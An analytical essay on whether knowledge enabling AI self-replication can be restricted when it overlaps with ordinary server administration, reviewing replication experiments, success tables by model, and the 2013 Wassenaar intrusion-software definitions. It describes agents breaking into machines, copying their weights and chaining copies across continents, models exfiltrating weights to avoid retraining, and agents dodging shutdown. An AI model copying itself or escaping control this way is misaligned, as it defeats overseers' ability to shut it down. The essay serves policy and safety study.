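# Can the knowledge that lets AI copy itself be controlled when it is ordinary systems administration?

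## What it would mean to control the knowledge behind AI replication

Autonomous replication happens when an AI system sets up a working copy of itself on another machine without human help. Researchers have produced it many times in test environments. Most of the work is moving large files, installing software, starting a program and keeping it running. Server administrators do these things every day, and manuals and web forums are full of instructions for them. AI companies already try to keep some dangerous knowledge, such as protocols for making biological weapons, out of their models, and they could try the same with knowledge of replication. Their success would depend on whether anyone can distinguish that knowledge from what a competent server administrator knows.

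### Models, servers and the people who run them

An AI language model is a file or set of files containing numbers called weights, and whoever has the weights can run the model. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) used Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, a Chinese model whose weights take up about 119 gigabytes and fit on an ordinary laptop's disk. But running it requires two data-centre graphics processors, which rent for $5 to $8 an hour.

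Running a model requires an inference server, a program that loads the model's weights and uses them to answer requests. To make the model an agent, which takes actions with tools, developers add a harness, software that gives the model tools, instructions and memory. The harness passes the model's commands to the computer, feeds the results back, and repeats until the task is done. In late 2024, the best harnesses raised average success on a standard set of software problems by almost 40% over the best model with a minimal harness, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*. A full copy of an agent therefore needs the weights, the inference server and the harness.

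Not every agent can access its own weights. Anyone can download, run and alter an open-weight model, while the developer of a closed model keeps the weights on its own servers and sells access over the internet. An agent built on a closed model can copy its harness, but the copy still sends every request to the developer's servers and stops working if the developer turns those servers off. For that reason, Pan, Dai and colleagues mainly tested models they could download in *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025).

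Systems administrators set up servers, install and update software, copy data and fix what breaks. DevOps engineers (from "development" and "operations") write programs that do much the same work, so one person can deploy software to hundreds of machines.

Suppose an insurance company runs a customer assistant on an open-weight model, and its server has become too slow. An engineer rents a bigger one, checks the disk space and graphics memory, copies the weights across, installs the inference server and the harness, starts them and sends a few test questions. If the answers look right, the engineer sends customer traffic to the new machine, sets the software to restart after a crash, and switches the old server off the next day. For a day, there are two working copies of the same AI system. Nobody would find this alarming, because an employee made the copy on machines the company pays for.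 The engineer could also give the whole job to the assistant, which would then be copying itself.

### What counts as replication

Pan and colleagues use a working definition in which an AI system replicates when it "autonomously creates a running, separated copy of itself", with the same functions, on a device it can access. A copied file does not count until it is running and can take instructions. A copy that fails when the original stops does not count either, because it is not separate. Installing a different model is not replication, since that model and its server could not repeat the process.

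Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) write in *Dive into the Agent Matrix* that to replicate itself, an agent must reproduce its weights, application code and runtime environment (the supporting software a program needs) on other machines without human supervision. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) uses nearly the same words. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, add that the system must also maintain its copies. They divide the ability to replicate into exfiltration, in which a model transfers its own weights to an outside server, and adaptation to the new surroundings.

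Permission is mostly missing from these definitions. Exfiltration implies theft, but the insurance company's assistant would meet Pan and colleagues' definition if it moved itself to a bigger server on request, as long as it worked out the steps alone. Zhang and colleagues mention unauthorised spreading only when they describe the risks. Leaving out permission is sensible when measuring what a system can do, but it would work badly in a prohibition, which would then also ban moves that someone had requested.

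### Capability and tendency

A system may be able to replicate itself but never try to. Researchers call the ability a capability and the inclination to use it a propensity or tendency.

Zhang and colleagues built a test that separates the two. They put agents in charge of a service running on a cluster of machines and asked them to keep response times below 50 milliseconds as demand rose. The instructions did not mention replication. The normal remedy is to start more copies of the service with a standard command. Here the service was the agent itself, so replicating was the right answer. The researchers measured overuse, the share of trials in which an agent made more copies than the task required. Qwen-2.5-72b-instruct and Claude Sonnet 4 both replicated in all ten of their trials. The Qwen model made 66 copies in total and exceeded the required number in every trial, while the Claude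 model made 20 in total and never exceeded it.

In one variant of the test, the researchers forbade the agents to consume cluster resources. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had replicated in every trial before, never did so under this rule, while Claude Sonnet 4 still replicated every time. Ten trials per model is a small sample, and starting too many copies looks more like carelessness than an urge to spread. Still, the test makes it hard to treat a success rate as a measure of danger.

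There is little evidence that agents replicate unprompted. The UK AI Security Institute found that success rates on simplified replication tasks rose from under 5% in early 2023 to over 60% by summer 2025, but it found no evidence of spontaneous attempts. Researchers can induce the tendency, though. Air and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment in which Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues trained Claude 3 Opus on documents indicating that its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. The model exfiltrated its weights in 35 to 80% of trials, compared with 0.5% in the control condition.

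Taking knowledge away from a model can reduce its capability. It has no direct effect on tendency, which depends on training, instructions and circumstances.

### Knowledge, skill and act

Capability can be divided into knowledge, skill and the act itself. Knowledge is what a text or a model contains, such as how to start an inference server. Skill is the ability to finish a long task even when things go wrong. The act is copying a particular system onto a particular machine.

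Small models show the gap between knowledge and skill. *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (2026), by William Zhou and Daniel Freeman of the AI company Anthropic, reports tests of models with up to 30 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights). These models can already complete many of the individual steps but make mistakes when they put them together. Air and colleagues saw something similar. Once their agents had broken into a machine and begun copying, they usually failed because file transfers timed out or the agents ran out of working memory, not because they lacked facts.

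The knowledge also doesn't have to be inside the model. Zhang and colleagues gave their agents operations manuals and old logs to consult, as an employer would. In experiments by Air and colleagues, some agents noticed that the weights they needed were on Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models, and downloaded them without anyone suggesting it. So "replication-enabling knowledge" has to include whatever a system needs to know, whether it learned this in training or looked it up on the job. If a developer filters this knowledge out of a model, the model may still be able to find it with a web search.

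Legitimate and illegitimate copying differ at the act itself, in whether the owner of the machine, the account or the model has authorised it. The commands may not show the difference, since an engineer at the insurance company and an escaped agent could type the same ones. On detection, Air and colleagues similarly note that large model transfers and new inference servers are routine in companies that run AI. Their agents had to hack into their targets, which takes more distinctive knowledge, but an agent with access to a machine, or with money to rent one, does not need to hack.

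### Why copies worry people

If a program misbehaves on one server, someone can turn the server off. That doesn't stop independent copies on other machines, because each has its own weights and keeps running when the others stop. Air and colleagues at the research group Palisade write that once an agent has left its original infrastructure and started replicating, there is "no single off switch". In one of their runs, a single prompt led a model to copy itself through a chain of four machines on three continents in under three hours. Zhou and Freeman expect that small models may be months away from doing this on household devices such as television boxes. These models might take days to double in number, but there would be no central point from which to shut them off.

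Experts disagree about how seriously to take this. Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply* quotes Palisade's director, Jeffrey Ladish, who says a time is approaching when no one could shut down a rogue AI, as well as experts who think the test environments were far too easy. These experts have a point. Air and colleagues concede that each target had one simple weakness and no defences, and they think finding suitable machines on the open internet is probably the main obstacle. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), published in February, judged that loss of control would require several capabilities working together over long periods, which was beyond the systems of the time. Uuk and colleagues rate the evidence for autonomous replication as "speculative" because the two studies they assessed point in opposite directions. However, their search for studies ended in August 2025, and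 models have improved a great deal since. On the task that Air and colleagues set, Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, succeeded in 6% of the runs it did not refuse. Claude Opus 4.6, released nine months later, succeeded in 81%.

This could go wrong in two ways. A person might release a replicating agent on purpose, as criminals and states already release worms, programs that spread from computer to computer by themselves. That person can choose an open-weight model, retrain it and write any missing instructions into the prompt. Or an agent might replicate on its own initiative. It would need the tendency to replicate as well as the ability, and if it ran on a closed model, it would first have to steal or recreate that model's weights. Air and colleagues accept that current systems may have no lasting motive to replicate, but they worry that developers now train models to pursue long-term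 goals, which an agent is more likely to achieve if it keeps running.

Controlling knowledge is more useful against an AI agent acting alone, because it has no one to supply the knowledge it lacks. It can do little more than make replication harder for a determined person.

### Three senses of control

People who talk about controlling dangerous knowledge in AI can mean any of three things.

One approach is to filter what models learn. Developers can remove chosen material from the training data, or use "unlearning" methods to suppress it afterwards. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors, describes filtering as an effective way to limit dual-use knowledge, meaning knowledge with both legitimate and harmful uses, and as the hardest safeguard to remove from an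 open-weight model after release. It calls for developers to share filters for material such as bioweapon protocols, partly because no developer gains from having it in the training data. Developers do gain from training models on server administration, because they sell agents that do this work.

Another form of control is to restrict what models will do, and for whom. A company can train its model to refuse certain requests, run a classifier (a program that sorts text or actions into categories such as allowed and suspicious) over the traffic, or reserve some abilities for customers whose identity it has checked. These measures work best while the company runs the model itself, because anyone with the weights of an open model can train the refusals away. The Qwen models that Air and colleagues tested did often refuse, but they objected to "unauthorized access", meaning the break-in, rather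 than to the copying. Casper and colleagues also note that people can split some harmful tasks into subtasks that are harmless one by one, and replication already consists of such subtasks.

The third sense of control is legal regulation. A government can license or forbid the sale, export or publication of certain software and information, or it can punish certain acts. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI already requires developers to assess and mitigate the risk of loss of control, but it does not restrict the knowledge itself.

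A filter, a classifier or a statute needs a definition of what to remove, flag or forbid. To be useful here, that definition would have to cover the knowledge replication needs without also covering ordinary work. A rule against instructions for copying model weights to a new machine and starting an inference server would be too broad, because it would cover the work of the insurance company's engineer. Narrowing the rule to instructions for AI systems to copy themselves without permission would exclude the engineer's work, but an agent could replicate without any of the texts the rule covered.

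The closest precedent in computing is from 2013, when the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of states that coordinates export controls, tried to restrict trade connected with "intrusion software". It had to describe this software in terms that also covered the everyday work of people who defend computers. The United States faced a similar problem in biology when defining dual use research of concern, which is life sciences research whose results someone could foreseeably misapply to cause serious harm, because such experiments can also serve medicine.

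## The steps of replication and the ordinary jobs they match

A definition of replication-enabling knowledge has to specify particular things an agent does or knows. "Replicating" is too broad, because an agent that copies itself does a string of smaller jobs. Pan and colleagues divide these jobs into four milestones, and Air and colleagues divide them into eight. The seven steps below cover both lists and add keeping the copy running, which neither study scores.

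| Step | Routine job it matches | What, if anything, makes it illegitimate |
|---|---|---|
| Get a machine | Renting a server from a cloud company, or asking the IT department for one | Paying with stolen money, giving a false identity, or taking over someone else's machine |
| Gain access | Logging in with an account the owner issued | Entering without the owner's permission |
| Find and move the weights | Copying a large file between servers, or downloading it from a public site | Taking weights that a developer keeps private; nothing, if the weights are public |
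| Install an inference server | Installing software and the drivers it needs | Nothing in the installation itself, unless the machine's owner has not agreed to it |
| Start it | Starting a service | Using someone's processors and electricity without permission |
| Check that it answers | Sending a test question after an installation | Nothing |
| Keep it running | Monitoring, restarting after crashes, paying the bill | Hiding from the owner, or resisting an attempt to shut it down |

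Most of the right-hand column is about permission. The insurance company's engineer does everything in the middle column, and so would an agent that had escaped from its developer. Breaking into a machine is different because it requires knowing how to find and use a security flaw, not just having a password. Fraud also takes some knowledge that an honest customer doesn't need, such as how to pass a cloud company's identity checks under a false name. But moving the weights and installing, starting and testing the model take the same knowledge whether or not the copy is legitimate. Keeping the copy running is also ordinary work until the owner starts looking for it, after which it takes skills that malware writers have and most administrators lack.

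How much work it takes to move the weights depends on the agent. Copying the 119 gigabytes of Air and colleagues' Qwen model takes at least 16 minutes on a one-gigabit connection, but some agents can be copied without moving any weights. According to *personality self replicators*, a post on the Alignment Forum, small text files of about 50 kilobytes define OpenClaw and similar agents, which run on whatever model their owner connects them to. Anyone who copies those files and connects them to the same company's model has a second agent with the same instructions. Pan and colleagues would not count this copy as replication, because it depends on the company's servers.

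### How Palisade tested the steps

Air and colleagues ran more than 1,000 trials at Palisade. Most used a single server with two containers, which are sealed-off environments that behave like separate computers. The agent ran in one container, and the other held a web application with a security flaw that the researchers had built in. One prompt told the agent to break into the second container and set up a working model and harness there. The prompt gave the target's address but did not describe the flaw, and nobody helped the agent after that.

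With the Qwen models, the agent that broke in launched a second agent to do the copying. The researchers split the work so that the second agent could start with an empty context window, which holds the text a model can work with at once. The Claude and GPT models had large enough context windows to do both in one session.

Claude and GPT are closed models, so their agents copied Qwen3.5-122B-A10B instead of their own weights. These agents' results measure how well they can install *a* model on a machine they have broken into, which isn't self-replication in the strict sense. Air and colleagues included them to estimate what open-weight models will manage once they catch up. The difference hardly matters for the question of knowledge, because installing someone else's model takes the same work as installing your own.

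The researchers recorded how far each run got and counted a run as successful if the new copy answered a request. The table shows how many runs reached each milestone on the first target. It leaves out runs in which the model refused the task, as some models often did.

| Model | Runs not refused | Full control of target | Found weights | Copied weights | Started server | Copy answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
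| Claude Opus 4 | 36 | 36 | 35 | 8 | 4 | 2 (6%) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 | 37 | 37 | 32 | 26 | 6 (16%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36 | 35 | 35 | 35 | 34 | 29 (81%) |
| GPT-5 | 47 | 45 | 42 | 20 | 0 | 0 (0%) |
| GPT-5.1 | 85 | 77 | 78 | 22 | 1 | 0 (0%) |
| GPT-5.4 | 36 | 34 | 34 | 29 | 12 | 12 (33%) |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 47 | 30 | 12 | 9 | 9 | 9 (19%) |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 25 | 9 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 (0%) |
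| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 31 | 25 | 7 | 4 | 4 | 4 (13%) |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 48 | 28 | 27 | 27 | 16 | 16 (33%) |

(GPT-5.1 found the weights once more often than it gained control because the files sat on the agent's own machine, where it could find them before breaking in anywhere.)

### Which half improved

Claude Opus 4 took full control of the target in all 36 of its runs. It located the weights in 35, copied them across in only eight, and had a working copy at the end of two. Opus 4.6 took control in 35 of 36 runs and finished the process in 29.

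The overall success rate is the share of runs that gained control multiplied by the share of those runs that finished. For Opus 4 that is 100% × 6% = 6%, and for Opus 4.6 it is 97% × 83% = 81%. The share that gained control fell slightly, so the whole improvement came from more of those runs finishing. The same happened between GPT-5 and GPT-5.4, where the share that gained control stayed at about 95% while the share of those runs that finished rose from zero to 35%.

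Later Claude models also got further through the steps. Opus 4 mostly got stuck on moving the weights. Six months later, Opus 4.5 usually moved them and often started the server, but in 20 of the 26 runs where the server started, the copied model never responded. Opus 4.6 got past that step too. On these targets, the Claude and GPT models improved over the year at the administrative work that follows the break-in.

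Chance is unlikely to explain the gap between Opus 4 and Opus 4.6. With 36 runs each, their 95% confidence intervals are roughly 2–18% and 65–90%. But Air and colleagues deliberately made the targets easy, and a model that already breaks in every time has no room to get better at it. The newer models could have improved just as much at hacking without the table showing it. The table does show that administrative work held these models back when breaking in was easy. It doesn't show whether breaking in or administration is harder on a well-defended server, where more of the runs would presumably have failed at the break-in.

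The Qwen models also fit the pattern less well, because breaking in was still a real obstacle for models of their size. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B and its successor, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, have the same number of parameters, but the older model gained control of the target in 36% of runs and the newer one in 81%. The share of those runs that went on to finish changed much less, from none of nine to four of 25. Qwen3.6-27B failed in 20 runs before gaining control and in 12 afterwards.

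Some of the Qwen failures have little to do with either half. Qwen3.5-122B-A10B gained control in 30 runs, but in 15 of them the second agent never started. Those 15 runs failed at handing over the job, which an agent working alone would not need to do.

Air and colleagues attribute most of the remaining failures to transfer timeouts and full context windows "rather than capability limits". This explanation covers only the Qwen models, since Claude and GPT worked without a second agent. The distinction between timeouts and capability is also odd, because planning around timeouts is part of an administrator's skill. An experienced administrator knows that a 119-gigabyte file may take longer to copy than the session lasts, and sets up the transfer to continue in the background and resume if the connection drops. Keeping pages of installation messages from filling the context window is also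 part of the skill.

The weaker models weren't necessarily missing any *facts*. Opus 4 copied the weights correctly eight times, so it must have known how to do it or been able to work it out, but it couldn't do it reliably. If that is right, most of the difference between 6% and 81% is a matter of skill, and it would have been hard to describe what changed with a list of forbidden facts.

### The chain across four machines

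Air and colleagues also tested whether the copies could repeat the process, since a copy that can't make further copies is much less of a worry. In the containers, they saved the state of each successful copy and set it to work on a new target with a different kind of flaw. Qwen3.5-122B-A10B succeeded in 19% of runs at the first target, 9% at the second and 6% at the third. If each copy made a single attempt, three successes in a row would happen about once in a thousand tries, but a real replicator could try again.

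The chain across three continents was a stricter test because no researcher intervened between copies. Qwen3.6-27B copied itself from a rented machine in Canada to others in the United States, Finland and then India. Each copy broke into the next machine through a different flaw, transferred the weights and harness, started a server and passed on the original prompt. The researchers stopped the experiment once a copy was working on the fourth machine.

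The demonstration is impressive, though people had already done part of the job. They had rented machines with the right graphics processors and set up each one so that the same target name led to the next machine in the chain, so the agent never had to search for a victim. The applications also exposed login details for the machines they ran on, which Air and colleagues say real applications rarely do.

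Replication also depends on hardware. Even the smaller Qwen3.6 models ran on a data-centre graphics processor, which rents for $1 to $2 an hour, and only a small fraction of internet-facing servers have suitable hardware. Of the seven steps, the experiment tested those from gaining access to checking that the copy answers, but not getting a machine or keeping the copy running.

### Replication without a break-in

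In March 2025, Pan and colleagues had already tested self-replication without requiring a break-in. They gave each system login details in its prompt and told it to replicate itself on a new container. A simplified version of a cloud company's sign-in service then assigned the machine. Larger models had two hours and smaller ones had 40 minutes. A trial succeeded if the model and its harness were running on the new machine and replied to a greeting.

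Of the 32 systems tested ten times each, 11 copied themselves at least once. The best two, built on Mistral-Large-Instruct-2411 and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, succeeded in seven of their ten trials. The system built on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, a model that can run on a mid-range personal computer, succeeded in three.

In the records of these trials, the AI systems work much like a new employee in the first week. One system, built on Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, began with a three-part plan to get an access token, start the machine and replicate itself there. By its fifteenth step it had realized it should start the model server with "the correct script", and two rounds later it had found that script. It finished in 32 steps. Pan and colleagues sort the obstacles into commands that didn't suit the situation, correct commands run on a machine that wasn't ready for them, and commands the system used incorrectly.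 People who install software on servers commonly run into all three.

The researchers also made the job harder by leaving some necessary packages off the installation list, so the systems had to work out which were missing and install them. In further tests, the machines had missing tools, a restricted network or too little disk space, and some attempts at copying still succeeded. An administrator who inherits a badly kept server deals with the same problems.

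In Palisade's tests, Claude Opus 4 finished only 6% of its runs after gaining full control, compared with 70% for Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct in these tests, even though Opus 4 came out eight months later and was a far stronger model. Differences in set-up probably explain most of the gap. The folder that Pan and colleagues' systems had to copy contained ready-made scripts for starting the model server, and Qwen2.5-32B is about a quarter the size of the model that Opus 4 had to install. A model's replication rate therefore depends on the set-up. A few prepared files can make up for a good deal of missing skill, and companies routinely write such files to make their own installations repeatable.

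Models with greater general ability succeeded more often. Across the 32 systems, success rate had a correlation of 0.69 with the average score on LiveBench, a broad test of language models, and about 0.7 with the language and coding scores taken separately. No system with an average score below 39 succeeded. These abilities tend to rise together, so the figures can't show which of them is responsible for the success. But they are what we would expect if replication is mostly a matter of being good at using computers, and they give no sign of a separate body of replication knowledge that only some models have.

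### Small models on household devices

Installing a model is much harder on an unfamiliar device than on a server built for the purpose. Zhou and Freeman concentrated on this step. According to 华尔街见闻's *Claude团队又搞事* (2026), a Chinese news report on their study, ordinary automated programs fail at this step because every device has its own drivers, software versions and memory limits. A conventional worm carries fixed instructions and fails when they don't suit the device, while a language model can read the error message and try something else.

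Zhou and Freeman had Qwen3.5-9B try to get another small model running on nine kinds of hardware, including a Mac, a gaming graphics card and a hobbyist circuit board. Qwen succeeded on eight.

The researchers also let small models leave notes for later copies. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* that success at the set-up task rose from 45% in the first generation to as much as 84% in later ones. Administrators keep similar notes, called runbooks, for their colleagues. The result affects whether anyone can control the knowledge, because the later copies used knowledge that hadn't existed until earlier copies wrote it down.

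In another experiment the researchers bought 15 unbranded Android television boxes for about $55 each and ran a 26-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 4 across them. No single box had enough memory for the model, so each ran a small piece of it. Together they produced 0.39 tokens (word fragments) a second, so a 500-token answer would take more than 20 minutes. 华尔街见闻 also reports the researchers' calculation for Kimwolf, a real network of more than two million hijacked devices, most of them cheap boxes and routers. Such a network could hold about 133,000 copies of the model, with a combined output roughly equal to that of 40 data-centre graphics processors.

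A single cheap device can do far less. *A language model on the computer that runs my lights* (Saxton, 2026) describes putting a one-billion-parameter model on a home controller with 4 gigabytes of memory and giving it three rules and a list of three devices it could use. The model followed the rules, but then tried to switch on a garage light that was not on the list and did not exist.

The experiment closest to full replication used eight cloud machines imitating Android devices. The researchers placed an AI worm on one of them and told it to find the others, copy itself to each and get a model working there. GLM-5.2, a larger open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, reached all eight in four of five trials and seven in the other. No other open-weight model in the test completed the whole cycle. GLM-5.2 ran on a separate server because the imitation devices were too small for it,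 and it spread an eight-billion-parameter model rather than itself.

### What the sceptics say

Gregory Kurtzer, founder of Rocky Linux, a free operating system used on servers, criticized Zhou and Freeman's study. He pointed out that the researchers' own software launched the AI programs, that the researchers told the programs to spread, and that they had left the target machines open without a login. In a post that Nolan quotes, he called the experiment "engineered to succeed". According to the Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026), the AI researcher Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and the journalist Brandon Vigliarolo made similar objections. Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, took the study more seriously, as a reminder to watch for thresholds in what models can do.

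Kurtzer is right that this was not self-replication, because GLM-5.2 did not leave a running copy of itself on another machine, as Pan and colleagues' definition requires. Zhou and Freeman accept much of the rest of his argument. They call the result an upper bound because of the missing login, and Saxton quotes them as saying, "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator". By their own rough estimate, small models will match GLM-5.2 on this test by the end of 2026, provided those models keep improving at their past rate.

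His other objections matter less for the question of knowledge. Whether someone told the agent to spread matters for judging its tendency to replicate, but the experiment tested its ability. Because the devices required no login, we can't use the experiment to estimate how often an agent would get into real ones. It is still a fairly good test of the work that comes after access, which is the part that resembles systems administration. A nine-billion-parameter model completed the installation on eight of nine kinds of hardware.

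The complaint that Palisade's targets were easy to break into is a strong objection to the claim that AI worms are about to overrun the internet. It does little to undermine the claim that models have learned to install and start other models, because what the agents did once inside didn't depend on how hard it was to break in.

### Money, and staying alive

The experiments provide the least evidence about the beginning and end of the process. One exception is *RepliBench*, a set of 20 tasks from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) that tests the components of replication separately. The tasks cover obtaining weights and computing power, copying onto that computing power, and persisting there. In one task, the agent has to pass financial services' identity checks, and in another it has to buy computing power from a cloud company. AISI's figures for the rise from under 5% to over 60% come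 from 11 of the 20 tasks.

In the third quarter of 2025, the five best models were good at getting money and machines, but worse at copying themselves onto a machine and keeping their access to it. Palisade found a similar weakness at copying in Opus 4, a 2025 model, which copied the weights in fewer than a quarter of its runs. Opus 4.6 copied them in 35 of 36 runs, so this weakness may not have lasted much beyond the institute's measurements. Neither Palisade nor Pan and colleagues give a comparable figure for keeping access.

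Scores on separate tasks can also make a model look more capable than it is. An agent that gets each of seven steps right 90% of the time will complete all seven less than half the time, if the failures are independent. The institute describes its tasks as simplified versions of the real actions, and wrote that the models it had tested by late 2025 were unlikely to succeed in real conditions. A year later, Zhou and Freeman's small models still had trouble joining the steps.

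Persistence gets the least attention of the steps. Air and colleagues counted a replication as successful once the copy answered a request, and Pan and colleagues once it returned a greeting. *SOCK* (2025) presents a self-replication benchmark meant to fill this gap, on the grounds that earlier experiments often leave out persistence and neglect practical limits such as paying for computing power. People who run servers know that a working service can go down within days because a disk fills up, an update breaks something or a payment fails.

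The cost of renting machines would by itself be a serious obstacle for an agent. At $5 to $8 an hour, the hardware for one copy of the largest Qwen model costs between $3,600 and $5,800 a month. One of the smaller Qwen3.6 models would still cost at least $720 a month. An agent would have to earn or steal that money for each copy. A copy on a hijacked machine pays no rent, but it has to stay hidden from the owner, who may notice that the graphics processors are unusually busy. Pan and colleagues did see some systems avoid a shutdown, but the researchers had instructed them to, and nobody in the test environment was trying very hard to find them.

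## How the 2013 export controls defined intrusion software

Commercial spyware has to get into a machine without its owner's permission and stay hidden there, as an escaped AI agent would. In December 2013 the states of the Wassenaar Arrangement agreed to control exports connected with such spyware, which required them to define "intrusion software".

### How the Wassenaar Arrangement works

The Wassenaar Arrangement covers weapons as well as dual-use goods. According to Privacy International's *A guide to the Wassenaar Arrangement* (2013), 33 states founded it in the Dutch town of Wassenaar in July 1996, and 41 took part by 2013. It replaced a Cold War committee through which 17 states had kept weapons and technology from the Soviet bloc and China. The new arrangement is looser because no member can veto another's sale and each decides for itself how to apply the shared lists (Ruohonen and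 Kimppa, *Updating the Wassenaar Debate Once Again*, 2019).

The members agree on changes to those lists by consensus every December. The lists have no legal force until each government writes them into national law, with its own licence conditions and exceptions. A company can still export a listed item, but it needs a licence. Emailing a file to another country counts as an export, and under American rules so can explaining controlled technology to a foreign colleague in the next office, which lawyers call a "deemed export".

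### The spyware trade

After the Arab uprisings of 2011, archives of the fallen governments showed that Western companies had sold them surveillance technology. One such company was Hacking Team of Italy, whose documents leaked shortly before Collin Anderson (2015) submitted *Comments to the U.S. Department of Commerce* jointly with Human Rights Watch and several digital rights groups. The submission lists Bahrain, Ethiopia, Saudi Arabia and Sudan among the company's clients. A rival product, FinFisher, exploited weaknesses in how programs update themselves to install spyware without the target noticing. Its makers marketed it to secret police agencies, according to Just Security, a website on national security law.

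Export Law Blog reported at the time that Britain had proposed the control on intrusion software. Several human rights groups supported it. The members of the Wassenaar Arrangement adopted it on 4 December 2013, along with a separate control on systems for monitoring internet traffic. The European Union put the intrusion software control into force a year later.

### The definition, clause by clause

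To count as intrusion software, a program has to satisfy both halves of the definition, and each half offers two ways of doing so.

| | What the program does | What the words mean |
|---|---|---|
| A | Avoids detection by "monitoring tools" | Gets past antivirus programs, firewalls and similar products |
| B | Defeats "protective countermeasures" | Gets around techniques that keep a computer from running harmful code |
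| C | Extracts data, or modifies system or user data | Copies someone's messages, for example, or changes a settings file |
| D | Modifies the "standard execution path" of a program | Makes a program run instructions that come from outside it |

The program must be "specially designed or modified" to do A or B, and it must also do C or D.

C excludes almost nothing, because nearly every program reads or changes data. D is more specific because it concerns changes to a program's standard execution path, which is roughly the sequence of instructions its developers expected it to follow. An exploit is code that uses a flaw in a program to make it leave that path and follow the attacker's instructions.

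Researchers do the same thing to prove that a flaw is real. Someone who finds a flaw in a Windows program customarily demonstrates it by making the program open the calculator. This is harmless, but the program's developers never meant it to open the calculator, so the demonstration meets D. If it also gets around the computer's protections, it meets B. In a comment to the US government, the security researcher Sergey Bratus (2015) of Dartmouth College concluded that the definition covered every traditional demonstration of this kind. The British government's guidance exempted them, according to iTnews' *Infosec pros hit back over new UK software export controls*, so the same definition could have different effects in different countries.

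B depends on what "defeat" means. The text gives three examples of protective countermeasures. Data execution prevention stops a computer from treating stored data as instructions. Address space layout randomisation (ASLR) shuffles where parts of a program sit in memory, so that an attacker can't predict their locations. A sandbox limits what a program can reach elsewhere on the machine. People get around all three for ordinary reasons. For example, an owner who "jailbreaks" a phone to install software the manufacturer has not approved is escaping a sandbox.

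The scope of the controls therefore depends mostly on the phrase "specially designed." In *Considerations on Wassenaar Arrangement Control List Additions for Surveillance Technologies*, Collin Anderson reads it strictly. A product meets it only if its development gave it properties "peculiarly responsible" for fitting the description, so incidental usefulness to a spy isn't enough. But most countries had no definition of the phrase, according to Privacy International's *Export controls and the implications for security research tools*, and it had already confused exporters of other goods. An exploit is in any case specially designed to defeat protections, even if the person who wrote it wants the flaw fixed.

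The definition excludes debuggers, which programmers use to pause a running program and look inside it. It also excludes reverse engineering tools, hypervisors (which run several virtual computers on one machine), copy-protection software and programs for tracking lost devices. In *Why Wassenaar Arrangement's Definitions of "Intrusion Software" and "Controlled Items"* (July 2014), Bratus, Locasto and Shubina argued that no such list could work, because the definition describes techniques and the exclusions name finished products. A debugger contains a component that diverts a program from its normal path, plus windows and buttons for the programmer. If a developer releases that component alone, a judge might decide that it isn't a debugger and that the exclusion doesn't cover it. Yet developers improve debuggers mainly by improving components like this one.

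Most entries in the same part of the list avoid this difficulty because they contain a number. On the day the members adopted the intrusion software control, they raised a threshold for computers from 3 to 8 "weighted teraflops", a measure of processing speed (Wassenaar Arrangement, *Summary of Changes*, 2013). An exporter can calculate whether a computer exceeds that threshold, but nobody has a comparable measure of how intrusive a program is.

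### Controlling the tools around the software

The members controlled systems, equipment and software specially designed or modified to generate, operate, deliver or communicate with intrusion software, and technology for developing intrusion software. They did not control intrusion software itself.

In the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Major changes made to the WA-LISTS 2012-2016* (2017), a set of slides for exporters, British export control official John King gave two reasons for not controlling intrusion software directly. Every piece of intrusion software is different, and a direct control would have made any infected computer a potential export violation. Someone whose laptop had a virus could have broken the law by taking it abroad on holiday. The drafters also told Privacy International that they wanted researchers and antivirus companies to be able to keep exchanging samples of malware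 (malicious software in general).

FinFisher's catalogue shows how the two steps fit together. FinSpy, the program that runs on the victim's device, meets the definition of intrusion software, but the licence requirement applied only to the products around it. Anderson classes FinSpy Agent, which an operator uses to send FinSpy commands, as software for operation; FinSpy Master, the server FinSpy reports to, as software for communication; and FinFly Web, which infects targets over a network, as software for delivery. These categories describe quite accurately what companies like FinFisher sell to governments.

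The control on technology applies directly to the development of intrusion software. In export law "technology" means technical data and assistance, so this is the part of the 2013 text that deals with knowledge. A researcher could therefore email a working exploit abroad without a licence but might need one to explain how to build it. Most Wassenaar technology controls cover development, production and use, but this one covers only development, which Anderson takes as evidence that the drafters were trying to be careful. He also doubts that controlling research would have helped, since knowledge of how to design intrusion software isn't especially exclusive.

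### Ordinary tools that fitted the text

Security products often have to intercept other people's programs at a chosen point, run their own instructions and then let the program continue. Programmers call this hooking. Microsoft published a library called Detours for hooking Windows programs. Developers use it to monitor, debug and repair software, and malware writers use it to attach malicious code. BlackICE, the first personal firewall for Windows, installed itself in a similar way, by altering the operating system's execution path.

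Bratus and colleagues say that Detours fits the definition of intrusion software, and that it also falls under the list of controlled items because it includes tools for managing its own hooks. This is only partly convincing. Detours plainly meets D, but Microsoft did not design it to hide from antivirus programs or break protections, so an exporter could argue that it fails the first half of the definition. The same objection applies to an example in the longer version that Bratus, Capelis and colleagues (2014) published that October. They point out that Firefox had more than ten thousand add-ons, all of which changed the browser's standard behaviour. But the add-ons do this through an interface that Firefox provides, without evading detection or protections.

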